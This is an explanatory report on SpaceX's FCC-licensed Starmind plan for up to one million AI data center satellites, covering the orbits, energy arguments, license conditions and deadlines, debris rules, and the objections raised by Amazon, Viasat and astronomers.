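# Starmind: the US approval of SpaceX's plan for up to one million AI data center satellites

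## What is Starmind, and why put data centers in orbit?

Starmind is a planned constellation, a group of satellites working as one system, that would serve as orbital data centers. The satellites would run AI chips on sunlight and send the results down to Earth. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, to deploy up to one million of them. It was the first such authorization in US history, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

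One million satellites is the maximum, and Starmind is not yet in operation. Musk told an investment conference in November that the first Starmind computers might launch in the third quarter of 2027, but called that timing a guess, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026). The license deadlines are much later, November 2033 for the first satellite and November 2040 for the whole constellation, according to Neenan (2026) in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX had applied in January under the name "SpaceX Orbital Data Center System". The name Starmind became public in June, when Zlatev (2026) reported the trademark in *SpaceX names its AI Orbital Data Center satellite constellation*.

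### Why building on the ground is slow

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips. The chips train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and they run the finished models when people ask for an answer, a picture or code. A traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts of electricity, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. A large AI data center can draw more than 100 megawatts, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as two million households do.

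Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the operator must remove with fans, chillers or cooling towers, and cooling towers evaporate water. The heat is also getting more concentrated. The IEA estimated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak power demand as 65 households.

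The same report estimated that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and projected that they would use 950 in 2030, around 3% of global demand. The agency now projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Generating three percent of the world's electricity for data centers is possible, but getting it to a particular site quickly is difficult. Grid connections are slow, planning offices are overwhelmed with applications, and residents increasingly fight data centers near their homes. Some American developers therefore plan to build gas-fired power stations on site, but the IEA found that a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center demands. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders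 jumped 70% in 2025, so it is unclear whether bypassing the grid saves any time.

Moving to orbit would solve only some of these problems. The case for it is mostly about power, land and permission, because a satellite needs no grid connection and has no neighbors to object. Satellites would still need chips, and the IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027. They would also need investors' money, which the agency lists among the things data center builders are scrambling for.

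### Orbits and sunlight

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. A satellite 700 km up moves at about 7.5 km per second and circles the planet in 99 minutes. Engineers describe an orbit mainly by its altitude and its inclination, or tilt relative to the equator. Orbits with nearly the same altitude and inclination form a shell. Within a shell, satellites follow one another around one or more rings, called planes. SpaceX asked for shells up to 50 km thick at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the notice that opened the application to public comment. The approved range was 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026).

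In most low orbits, a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every lap. At 700 km, a lap takes 99 minutes, and the satellite can spend up to 35 of them in shadow, when its solar panels produce nothing. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this by flying above the boundary between day and night, which forms a ring around the planet and passes near both poles. The Sun stays off to one side, so the panels can be in sunlight for nearly the whole lap.

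Keeping it there takes a trick, because the Earth travels around the Sun. An orbit that stayed fixed against the stars would face the Sun broadside in one season and edge-on three months later. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swivels the plane of the orbit. For a circular orbit the rate is

dΩ/dt = −(3/2) · J₂ · (R/a)² · n · cos i

where Ω is the direction in which the plane points, J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, R is the Earth's radius, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed and i is the inclination. To keep pace with the Sun the plane has to swivel eastward by 360 degrees a year, just under one degree a day. That requires cos i to be negative, so the inclination has to be more than 90 degrees. At 700 km the answer comes out at about 98 degrees: an orbit that runs almost over the poles and slightly backward against the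 Earth's rotation. Engineers call every orbit of this kind sun-synchronous. The dawn-dusk orbit is the sun-synchronous orbit that follows the day-night line.

The sunlight is not quite constant. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at 700 km passes through the Earth's shadow for up to about 19 minutes each orbit during roughly three months of the year, around one of the solstices. Over a year, it loses 3% or 4% of the sunlight.

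A solar panel in orbit produces roughly four or five times as much electricity a year as a panel of the same size in a desert. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts, or about 11,500 kilowatt-hours a year after subtracting the time in shadow. At a good desert site, a square meter of fixed panel receives something like 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year, and a panel that turns to follow the Sun perhaps 3,000. If the solar cells convert 22% of the light in both places, a square meter yields about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year in orbit and 550 to 660 in the desert. This rough estimate ignores radiation damage to the cells in space. The orbital panel also works through the night, so it needs far less battery storage.

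A factor of four or five is useful but not enormous. Solar farm panels are cheap compared with a rocket launch, so the gain has to cover a large added cost.

The gain also doesn't apply to the whole constellation. In March 2026 SpaceX gave the FCC a representative layout, in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to the plan's opponents:

| Altitude (km) | Inclination | Shells | Planes per shell | Satellites |
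|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 | about 30° | 25 | 30 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 | 97–98° | 22 | 1 | 244,882 |
| 946–978 | about 30° | 25 | 30 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 | about 99° | 22 | 1 | 253,858 |

The plan totals 998,240 satellites. Half would fly in near-polar, sun-synchronous orbits, and a heading on SpaceX's website, "It's always sunny in space," fairly describes that half. The other half would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, where every satellite would spend between a fifth and slightly more than a third of each orbit in shadow. Those satellites would need batteries or would have to stop computing in the dark.

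### SpaceX's case

SpaceX told the FCC in its application that it wanted to "accommodate the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The pitch on its public *Starmind* page is largely about electricity. SpaceX argues that power is getting hard to find on Earth, so satellites in sun-synchronous orbit are the fastest way to add computing. The satellites would collect sunlight with no weather or atmosphere in the way and would need no land or grid. They would shed heat as infrared light, without the chillers and cooling towers of a data center on the ground.

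In its March filing, SpaceX also told the FCC that orbital computing would cut emissions, disturb less land and avoid some of the environmental damage from expanding the grid. Rockets and re-entering satellites also harm the environment, though, and SpaceX promised in the same filing to study their effects on the atmosphere.

Musk has put the argument more strongly. In a February memo quoted in Built In's *Is SpaceX's xAI Acquisition a Moonshot or a Bailout?*, he wrote that supplying AI with electricity from the ground alone would bring hardship to communities and the environment, "even in the near term". The near-term claim is the weakest part of his argument. The IEA's projection, which already accounts for the bottlenecks, still has data centers on the ground roughly doubling their electricity consumption by 2030. SpaceX plans to begin mass-producing AI satellites in late 2027 at the earliest,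 too late to relieve a power shortage in 2026.

The case for orbit is stronger in the long term. The IEA sees a possible surge in demand after 2030, and if AI keeps growing for decades, a supply of energy that doesn't compete with towns and farms could become attractive. But most construction delays on the ground come from queues, permits and limited factory capacity for turbines and transformers, which governments and manufacturers can fix and have strong reasons to. If they do so before SpaceX can launch satellites cheaply and in bulk, orbit will lose much of its speed advantage. Cost is also disputed. Musk estimated in the memo that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing within two to three years, according to another Fortune (2026) article.

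In a widely quoted line, SpaceX called the launch of a million data center satellites a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The phrase refers to a scale that ranks civilizations by their energy use and grew out of a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. A Type II civilization uses the entire output of its star. The FCC repeated the phrase in its notice and explained it in a footnote. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. AI1, the satellite design on SpaceX's website, would supply its computers with 120 kilowatts on average, so a million of them would use 1.2 × 10¹¹ watts, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output.

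### The company behind the plan

SpaceX filed its application on Friday, January 30, 2026. The following Monday it announced that it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. The deal combined Musk's rockets, the social network X, Grok and the satellite internet service Starlink in one company reportedly worth $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. It also gave SpaceX a large need for computing, which the planned satellites could help meet. *xAI Blasts Off*, a newsletter account of the deal, points out that the merger could also finance xAI's competition with richer rivals.

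SpaceX's AI business currently runs on the ground. The company had to disclose its finances when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In the investor Tunguz's breakdown of the results, Starlink brought in 61% of revenue, rocket launches 22% and AI 17%. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while the AI segment spent $6.4 billion on data centers and on training Grok. In the first quarter of 2026, 76% of the company's capital spending went to AI, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Although Musk argues that the ground can't keep up, SpaceX has become a major provider of data centers there to others. The same Futurum analysis described a contract under which Anthropic, a competing AI developer, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its data centers. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025.

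SpaceX's shares began trading in June 2026. In the draft prospectus, the company warned investors that its orbital data centers involve "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability". The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* set this warning beside Musk's remark in January that AI in space was a "no-brainer". US law requires companies to list their risks, and the list protects them against lawsuits, as Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explained, so the contrast is easy to overstate. Still, SpaceX chose cautious words in a document where it could have been sued for overstating its prospects.

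Starlink would contribute its network to the plan as well as its profits. Starmind satellites would send their results by laser to Starlink satellites, which would relay them to ground stations. Starlink has also given SpaceX experience mass-producing and operating satellites, which no other company has done on anything like that scale.

### How large a million is

Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, lists 17,316 active satellites in orbit on November 26, 2026. Nearly two thirds of them, 11,177, belonged to Starlink. One million satellites would be 58 times the number of active satellites and 28 times the number of cataloged objects in orbit, which is 35,163 including dead satellites, spent rocket stages and debris.

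About 830 satellites of the AI1 design would use as much power as one 100-megawatt data center. A million of them, running all year at their average power, would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours, roughly what the IEA expects all data centers on Earth to use in 2030.

SpaceX's history is a reason for some caution about treating the one-million maximum as a forecast. The company originally sought to launch 42,000 Starlink satellites, as Newsweek noted, and years later it has about a quarter of that number in orbit, though this is still the largest constellation ever built.

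### Rival plans

Other companies are also working on orbital data centers, and some have flown hardware before SpaceX. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a test satellite in November 2025 with a single Nvidia H100, a chip made for data centers on the ground. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites carrying the company's own AI chips in tight formations in a dawn-dusk orbit. Google's 2025 design study used a cluster of 81 satellites as its example. According to Inquisitr, an outlet that produces its stories with AI tools, Google launched a Suncatcher satellite in October 2026, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, will carry out the project's first dedicated heavy-lift launch in 2029. Blue Origin also has its own orbital computing program.

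China started earlier, in May 2025, when a Chinese rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation. The company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab run the project and want to expand it to 2,800 satellites. The satellites mostly process data that they or other satellites collect, which is a more modest job than running AI models for people on the ground. According to Newsweek, Chinese state media reported in 2026 that the country intends to launch AI data centers into space over the next five years and to have an industrial-sized "Space Cloud" by 2030. If China meets that date, its system will be working three years before SpaceX's license requires any Starmind satellites to be in orbit.

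## What exactly did the FCC authorize?

The Space Bureau, the part of the FCC that licenses satellites, issued the Starmind order on November 25, 2026, as document DA 26-1273. It labeled the decision "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The Bureau rejected three formal petitions to deny the application and authorized up to one million satellites. But it accepted SpaceX's debris-mitigation plan only for satellites below 600 km, where SpaceX's own layout has room for fewer than 200,000. The company needs further approval to deploy the rest.

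### Where the satellites may fly

The layout that SpaceX filed in March was only an example, and FCC staff asked for specifics. In a letter of May 29, SpaceX (2026) replied with six groups of shells:

| Altitude (km) | Inclination | Shells | Planes per shell | Satellites per plane | Maximum satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550–568 | 26–32° | 10 | 30 | 333 | 99,900 |
| 565–585 | 97.7° | 10 | 2 | 4,999 | 99,980 |
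| 686–718 | 30° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 | 97.2° | 22 | 2 | 5,565 | 244,860 |
| 946–978 | 30° | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 | 99.4° | 22 | 2 | 5,770 | 253,880 |

The order has the same pattern, with two altitude bands below 600 km and four that start at 686 km or higher, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives the authorized range as 500 to 1,002 km, which starts 50 km below the lowest shell in SpaceX's letter. In the letter, each of the six shells often mentioned in news reports is a stack of 10 to 25 thin shells, roughly one to two kilometers apart.

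The maximums add up to 1,198,120, which is more than SpaceX may launch, so the company can choose how to divide the fleet among the groups. A full constellation would still put at least 800,000 satellites above 600 km. The four upper groups alone have room for 998,240 satellites, the same total as in March, before SpaceX added the two lower groups.

SpaceX planned to divide the computing by orbital inclination. According to isstracker.pl's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*, satellites in the higher sun-synchronous orbits, which are in sunlight more than 99% of the time, would do the computing that has to run constantly. Those closer to the equator would handle peaks in demand.

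### Why a radio regulator licenses satellites that use lasers

Starmind's main links would be laser connections between satellites, but the FCC licenses only radio. It assigns frequencies to commercial users so that they don't interfere with one another, as Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. Starmind comes under the FCC's authority because each satellite would also carry a radio in case the lasers failed.

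That radio would provide a tracking and command link, which operators use to monitor a satellite's condition and send it instructions. The FCC granted two frequency ranges for it, 18.8–19.3 GHz from satellite to ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz from ground to satellite, both in the Ka-band, which satellite internet companies use heavily. The satellites needed an FCC license because of these radios, but SpaceX called them "cold backup only" and told the FCC that normally no satellites would be transmitting by radio.

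SpaceX may use these frequencies on a non-interference, unprotected basis. It has no right to protection if another operator's signal interferes with a Starmind satellite. CircleID reports that SpaceX must immediately stop any Starmind transmission that causes documented harmful interference to others, and fix the problem. It must also coordinate with the other satellite operators in the band, including those that arrive later.

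These rights are limited, which could cause problems in an emergency. A satellite would use its radio only when something had gone wrong, and an operator must be able to reach a satellite to steer it away from a collision. SpaceX warned the FCC that restrictions beyond the normal rules could mean losing satellites. It also promised to use narrow beams and mostly its existing ground stations, which should make conflicts rare as long as failures happen one at a time. A software fault that disabled the lasers on thousands of satellites at once would be harder to manage.

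It is less clear whether SpaceX may send anything else over these radios. Its letter mentioned "limited transmissions" of other material, such as downloading a satellite's last AI results before disposing of it. CircleID describes the grant as covering only backup and emergency tracking and command, but Newsweek writes that SpaceX may also use radio to supplement the links between satellites. Either way, any such use would be minor, because SpaceX plans to send routine results by laser through Starlink.

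To get a radio license from the FCC, a satellite operator must also meet requirements that have little to do with radio. The agency has attached debris rules to its satellite licenses for two decades, and the Starmind order includes conditions on dead satellites, deadlines and reporting.

### The deadlines

A milestone is a date by which a licensee must have a stated number of satellites operating. Starmind has four:

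| Deadline | Time since the order | Satellites operating |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 7 years | 1 |
| November 25, 2035 | 9 years | 100,000 |
| November 25, 2038 | 12 years | 500,000 |
| November 25, 2040 | 14 years | the full constellation |

A satellite counts toward the deployment schedule only once it is working in its assigned orbit, according to GeekRadar. SpaceX could meet the schedule with a single satellite in the first seven years, but would then have to add half a million in the last two.

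The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working, so an earlier launch would make it expire earlier. The milestone dates are fixed regardless. If SpaceX launched in 2027, as Musk has suggested it might, the license would run until about 2042, two years past the final milestone. If it waited until the last permitted day in 2033, the license would run until late 2048.

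Reports differ on what the 2040 date means. Neenan writes that SpaceX will have to complete the constellation by then, and GeekRadar calls all four deadlines conditions for keeping the license. Newsweek writes that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites. These accounts can be reconciled, because one million is the most SpaceX may launch, and the FCC can't make a company build satellites but can set a date after which it may lose the right to build more.

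The date is a license condition, and there is little reason to think it is also SpaceX's forecast. The company's application contained no deployment schedule, as isstracker.pl noted, and SpaceX asked the FCC to waive its usual milestones, which typically require half of a constellation within six years. That would have required 500,000 satellites by November 2032, but the FCC gave SpaceX until November 2038.

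The new intervals appear to be borrowed from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies between countries. In 2019, the ITU adopted the same sequence for large constellations, requiring satellites in service within seven years of the filing, 10% of the constellation after nine years, half after twelve and all of it after fourteen. Counting from the date of the order gives 2040, so that year need not reflect an estimate of how fast SpaceX can build.

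### What a missed deadline would cost

Missing a milestone would put SpaceX's license at risk, but it is uncertain how much the company would lose. Under the rules for earlier constellations, an operator that fell short of a later milestone generally kept its working satellites but lost the right to add the rest. If the FCC treated Starmind the same way and SpaceX had 60,000 working satellites in November 2035, it would have to stop at that number, which is still more than five times the size of Starlink today.

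The FCC can also be flexible with a late operator. In June 2026 it ordered that Amazon Leo, Amazon's satellite internet constellation, would have weaker spectrum rights for one month for every month of delay, according to Canales (2026) in *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*. Such a penalty would hardly affect Starmind because it has no protected spectrum to lose.

SpaceX did not have to post a surety bond either. The FCC has traditionally required satellite operators to arrange one, which pays the government if they fail to build what they promised. Finviz reported that SpaceX had asked for a waiver. According to Canales, who used to work for Viasat, one of the companies that opposed the application, the Bureau in the end applied new rules that require no bond from systems outside a processing round.

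In a processing round, the FCC collects applications from companies that want the same frequencies, considers them together and has the winners share. A place in a round gives a company some protection from later applicants, so a company could take a place, build nothing and keep rivals out. Bonds and milestones exist largely to discourage that. SpaceX asked to skip the round, arguing that because it would accept interference and cause none, it "could not preclude other operators that want to use the band".

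This argument is sound for spectrum, and the bond would have been trivial anyway, since the old rules capped it at $5 million for a constellation, less than two and a half hours of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. But Starmind would also take up a lot of room in orbit. Other companies planning satellites between 500 and 1,002 km now have to plan around up to a million authorized satellites that may never be launched, and SpaceX has until 2033 to launch the first.

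The bond change is part of a wider loosening of FCC rules. In July 2026 the FCC overhauled its satellite licensing rules and set criteria for applications that it would presume acceptable. The agency described these as "bright-line criteria" for when an application serves the public interest, with closer review for exceptional circumstances (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Most of the package removed requirements, in keeping with the FCC's motto of "delete, delete, delete", but at least one change added a duty for operators to share space situational awareness data, which covers where objects are in orbit and where they are heading.

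### Dead satellites above 600 km

The FCC normally requires an operator to bring a satellite in low Earth orbit back into the atmosphere within five years of the end of its mission. This is fairly easy below 600 km, where there is enough air to slow a satellite down. SpaceX calculated that a dead 3,000 kg Starmind satellite would fall out of orbit in 1.2 years from 550 km and in 1.9 years from 585 km.

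A working satellite would come down faster and under control. SpaceX promised to reserve enough propellant for each satellite to change its speed by at least 50 meters per second at the end of its life and to make about 60 maneuvers to avoid collisions during the descent, which takes about three months. Its satellites averaged roughly 40 such maneuvers in all of 2025. The company also said it designs its satellites so that no piece would reach the ground with more than 15 joules of energy, about that of a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 meters. The Bureau accepted the debris plan for these lower satellites.

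The air thins quickly at higher altitudes, and a dead satellite near 1,000 km can stay in orbit for many decades or even centuries. FCC staff had told SpaceX that its application lacked required debris information. SpaceX supplied collision calculations for the shells below 600 km and said it would provide the rest before deploying anything higher. It asked the FCC to approve the entire fleet on condition that it later file a supplement confirming that the higher satellites met the rules.

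The Bureau also requires SpaceX to file a license modification containing its final debris plan before deploying satellites in the four upper bands, according to GeekRadar. The modification is a separate application, so the FCC can question or refuse it.

SpaceX separately asked for a waiver of the re-entry rule at altitudes between 600 and 2,000 km, so that it could move some dead satellites into disposal orbits around the Earth or send them into orbit around the Sun. The Bureau deferred this request. SpaceX still has to justify any alternative to re-entry before it deploys the satellites concerned.

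GeekRadar and Canales both report that the Bureau accepted the debris plan only below 600 km. SpaceX therefore still needs approval for its whole debris plan above that altitude, even for satellites it would dispose of normally by burning them up in the atmosphere. Some accounts mention only the deferred waiver, which understates what remains unapproved.

SpaceX argued for the waiver on the grounds that moving a satellite to another orbit "may be more reliable and sustainable than passive atmospheric reentry". This is a reasonable argument if the alternative is to let a dead satellite drift down for decades through orbits that others are using, but it is weaker if the satellite could use its engines to descend. Sending a satellite into orbit around the Sun would also take far more propellant than bringing it down. From 1,000 km, a satellite needs to change its speed by about 0.26 km per second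 to drop into the atmosphere and by at least 3 km per second to escape the Earth. The larger figure is 60 times the reserve that SpaceX promised for the lower satellites.

SpaceX could meet its 2035 milestone of 100,000 satellites without the missing approval by putting them all below 600 km. But the two lower groups in its layout hold at most 199,880 satellites, so the FCC will have to rule on the higher orbits before SpaceX can reach its 2038 milestone of 500,000, half the authorized total. By then SpaceX might have a hundred thousand satellites in orbit and factories producing more, which would make a refusal much harder than it would have been in 2026.

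In the meantime, SpaceX must report to the FCC by January 1 and July 1 each year how many satellites it has deployed and how many it has removed from service, according to Newsweek. The reports must also cover how many satellites communicated with the Earth and, GeekRadar adds, how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. Outsiders could learn from the reports whether the satellites use their radios as little as SpaceX expects.

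### What the FCC did not judge

The Bureau said that the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not for it to decide, Canales reports. Its approval is therefore not evidence that the FCC thinks Starmind would make money, or that its engineers checked whether the satellites could compete with a data center on the ground. The Bureau also said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith.

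The reported conditions also set no standard for computing efficiency or cooling, so a satellite could run its chips at half speed to avoid overheating and still comply. The milestones count satellites regardless of how much computing they do. SpaceX told the FCC that it planned to use different versions of the hardware in different shells, so a small satellite with a few chips could count as much toward the 100,000 due in 2035 as an AI1 supplying 120 kilowatts.

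## How did the application win approval, and who opposed it?

The FCC approved SpaceX's application just under ten months after the company filed it on January 30, 2026. The agency's Space Bureau accepted it for filing on February 4, which meant only that the FCC would consider it. Opponents had until March 6 to file petitions to deny, which are formal requests to refuse an application. SpaceX had until March 16 to answer, and the opponents had until March 23 to respond.

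The Bureau's November 25 order records opposition from Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to EconoTimes. Kuiper is the Amazon subsidiary that runs the Amazon Leo internet satellites, Viasat is another satellite internet company, and the society is the main organization of professional astronomers in the United States. The Bureau rejected all three petitions but didn't grant SpaceX everything it had asked for.

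### How the plan changed

In January SpaceX asked for permission to fly the satellites at any altitude between 500 and 2,000 km. In its petition, Amazon Leo (2026) pointed out that SpaceX also wanted 100 km of leeway at either end, which would have let it use almost any altitude in low Earth orbit. SpaceX had described the orbits of only three sample satellites out of a million.

In its March reply, SpaceX still referred to altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, but its example layout ran only from 686 to 1,002 km. In its May letter, SpaceX kept 1,002 km as the top and added the two groups of shells below 600 km. The upper limit in the order therefore matches one SpaceX had already set for itself.

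SpaceX probably gained more from adding the lower groups than it lost by giving up the higher orbits. Every satellite in the March layout would have flown above 600 km, and in January the FCC had put off a decision on Starlink satellites above that altitude. If the Bureau had done the same with the March layout, SpaceX could not have launched any of those satellites. The May layout had room for almost 200,000 satellites below 600 km.

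The application also asked the FCC to waive four sets of rules, and SpaceX made a separate request about re-entry:

| Rule | What SpaceX wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Processing round | To apply without being grouped with rivals | The Bureau licensed Starmind outside a round |
| Milestones | No deployment deadlines | The Bureau set four deadlines, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Surety bond | No bond | New FCC rules required none |
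| Standard technical form | To describe sample orbits only | SpaceX filed a fuller layout in May |
| Re-entry of dead satellites | Other disposal methods above 600 km | The Bureau deferred the request |

### Amazon

Amazon had several business reasons to oppose the plan. Amazon Leo competes with Starlink, and orbital data centers might one day undercut Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also owns Blue Origin, which competes with SpaceX in orbital computing.

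Amazon's main argument was that the application was incomplete. FCC rules required applicants to state how many orbital planes they would use and how many satellites each would hold, and required the agency to dismiss applications that omitted such details. Amazon asked for a dismissal that would let SpaceX apply again once it had a real design. It also called the plan unrealistic. The world launched a record 4,526 satellites in 2025, and at that rate, launching a million would take more than 220 years. This calculation shows the scale of the plan but assumes that launch rates never rise, and SpaceX is counting on Starship, its large reusable rocket, to raise them enormously.

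Amazon also accused SpaceX of warehousing, or holding rights to spectrum or orbits without a firm plan to use them. It could quote SpaceX to support its objection. On January 20, in a proceeding about the FCC's satellite rules, SpaceX had argued that surety bonds should be high enough "to deter speculative applications" and that the agency should enforce milestones strictly, but ten days later it asked to be exempt from both requirements.

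SpaceX replied that Amazon was contradicting itself by calling the plan both unlikely to happen and a threat to competition. This reply was weak because a license can hinder other operators even if the satellites never fly. SpaceX's points about Amazon's own record were stronger. In February the FCC had waived the processing-round rules for some frequencies in Amazon's second-generation constellation, although Amazon hadn't asked it to. SpaceX also said it had never tried to keep others out of its orbits, whereas Amazon had once asked the FCC to make SpaceX keep its second-generation Starlink satellites at or below 580 km.

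The companies also disagreed about safety. Amazon argued that a million satellites would need to dodge other objects almost continuously and would form a "wall", leaving other companies fewer safe times to launch. Even if SpaceX disposed of 99% of its satellites properly, 10,000 would be left over, more than three times the number in Amazon's planned constellation.

SpaceX answered that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km, a figure it got by treating each orbital plane as a tube one kilometer across and adding up the tubes' volumes. The arithmetic is right, but volume is a poor measure of collision risk because the satellites move at about 7 km per second along paths that cross. The American Astronomical Society (2026) compared the argument to telling Indianapolis 500 drivers not to worry about crashing because their cars take up so little of the track.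 SpaceX's experience is better evidence, since it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without seriously restricting launch times and had moved some out of the way of Amazon's launches.

The Bureau rejected Amazon's petition but addressed some of its objections. It set deadlines and still requires the missing debris plan for the higher orbits. Amazon had wanted the FCC to demand that plan before approving any part of the application.

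Amazon asked for a vote by the full Commission, but the Space Bureau decided the Starmind application instead. The full Commission had voted on the first-generation Starlink constellation in 2018, Amazon's own constellation in 2020 and second-generation Starlink in 2022.

### Viasat

Viasat provides internet service from geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km up and stay above the same spot on the ground. It competes with SpaceX's Starlink, and the two companies were already fighting over the Ka-band, the frequencies that Starmind would use for its backup radio. SpaceX accuses Viasat of using part of that band without authorization for more than seven years.

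Viasat (2026) asked the FCC to keep parts of its petition confidential. According to SpaceX's reply, Viasat's interference case assumed that every Starmind satellite would transmit in the Ka-band continuously and at the same time. SpaceX said the radios were only a backup for the lasers. It also urged the FCC to ignore Viasat until the agency had canceled Viasat's licenses, though those licenses had no bearing on whether Starmind would cause interference.

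If SpaceX described Viasat's assumption fairly, the assumption was far too pessimistic about normal operation. But SpaceX didn't say how many radios might be on at once if something went wrong. The astronomers asked for that number and for how long each satellite would transmit. WISPA, a trade group for wireless internet providers, had a similar complaint. Its members use 18.8–19.3 GHz for links between fixed antennas, and it urged the FCC not to accept SpaceX's assurances "at face value", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon's Petition to Deny SpaceX Application*. SpaceX replied that its signals would stay within the power limits that protect such links. It added that only links dating from 2000 or earlier may still use the band, and that satellite operators can require them to move.

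The Bureau put the risk of interference on SpaceX, whose radios have to give way to everyone else's. This is a reasonable result for Viasat in principle, but it depends on whether someone can trace the interference to a Starmind satellite.

Viasat also warned about congestion and collisions. SpaceX replied that Viasat had offered no new evidence, and that opponents of the plan assumed much higher failure rates than SpaceX's experience justified. SpaceX said it had only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation (one satellite working for one year is one satellite-year). Starlink satellites fly low enough for atmospheric drag to bring down failed satellites, so this record is weaker evidence about orbits near 1,000 km.

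The dispute continued while the FCC was considering Starmind. On August 31, SpaceX asked the agency to block or restrict a new Viasat satellite, arguing that it would interfere with Starlink, as donmcgee (2026) reported in *SpaceX Petitions FCC to Block Viasat Satellite Authorization Over Starlink Interference Concerns*.

### The astronomers

The American Astronomical Society doesn't compete with SpaceX, though its members depend on the telescopes it wants to protect. Besides objecting to SpaceX's plan, it asked the FCC in May to refuse Blue Origin's application for up to 51,600 data center satellites (American Astronomical Society, 2026).

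The society argued that Starmind would damage observations in visible light, infrared and radio, and so waste billions of dollars that taxpayers had spent on observatories. In its simulations, tens of thousands of sunlit satellites were above the horizon for much of the night, anywhere on Earth. It asked the FCC to require SpaceX, before launching anything, to carry out or pay for a study of the damage to federally funded telescopes and the cost of that damage.

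SpaceX responded much more politely to the astronomers than to its competitors. It said it was designing the satellites to be too faint for most people to see. It also said it had begun working with the National Science Foundation, which funds many American observatories, on the sunlight the satellites would reflect and the infrared heat they would give off. But it told the FCC that the agency had no jurisdiction over satellite brightness.

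The society replied that SpaceX had set the same brightness target for Starlink, and that most Starlink satellites still miss it. It added that the target was meant for a modest number of satellites, and that SpaceX had offered no way to limit the combined effect of a million. It also complained that SpaceX had misread its petition as a demand for an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), when the society had asked for a study of the cost to telescopes.

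The Bureau agreed with SpaceX about jurisdiction, so the ruling didn't settle whether the astronomers were right about the damage. Smith reported that after the decision, the society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. This is a serious gap because, even if SpaceX's promises to astronomers are sincere, the Bureau believes it has no power to refuse a satellite for being too bright.

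### Public comments and the FCC chairman

Members of the public sent so many informal comments that SpaceX said it couldn't answer each one. Many were about the night sky, pollution from launches and re-entries, and the effects of artificial light on wildlife and human sleep. The American Astronomical Society had urged people to comment. The International Astronomical Union, the European Southern Observatory and Britain's Royal Astronomical Society filed comments against the plan, according to Astronomy's *New satellite constellations could ruin the night sky, astronomers warn*.

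Some other commenters wanted changes or more information. NASA asked for the satellites' orbits and launch schedule so it could plan its missions. It also worried that the lasers might disturb scientific instruments and the star trackers that spacecraft use to orient themselves. SpaceX promised to coordinate with NASA. Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in the license that SpaceX had no right to particular orbital shells. SpaceX called this a truism and objected that the condition would apply only to its license.

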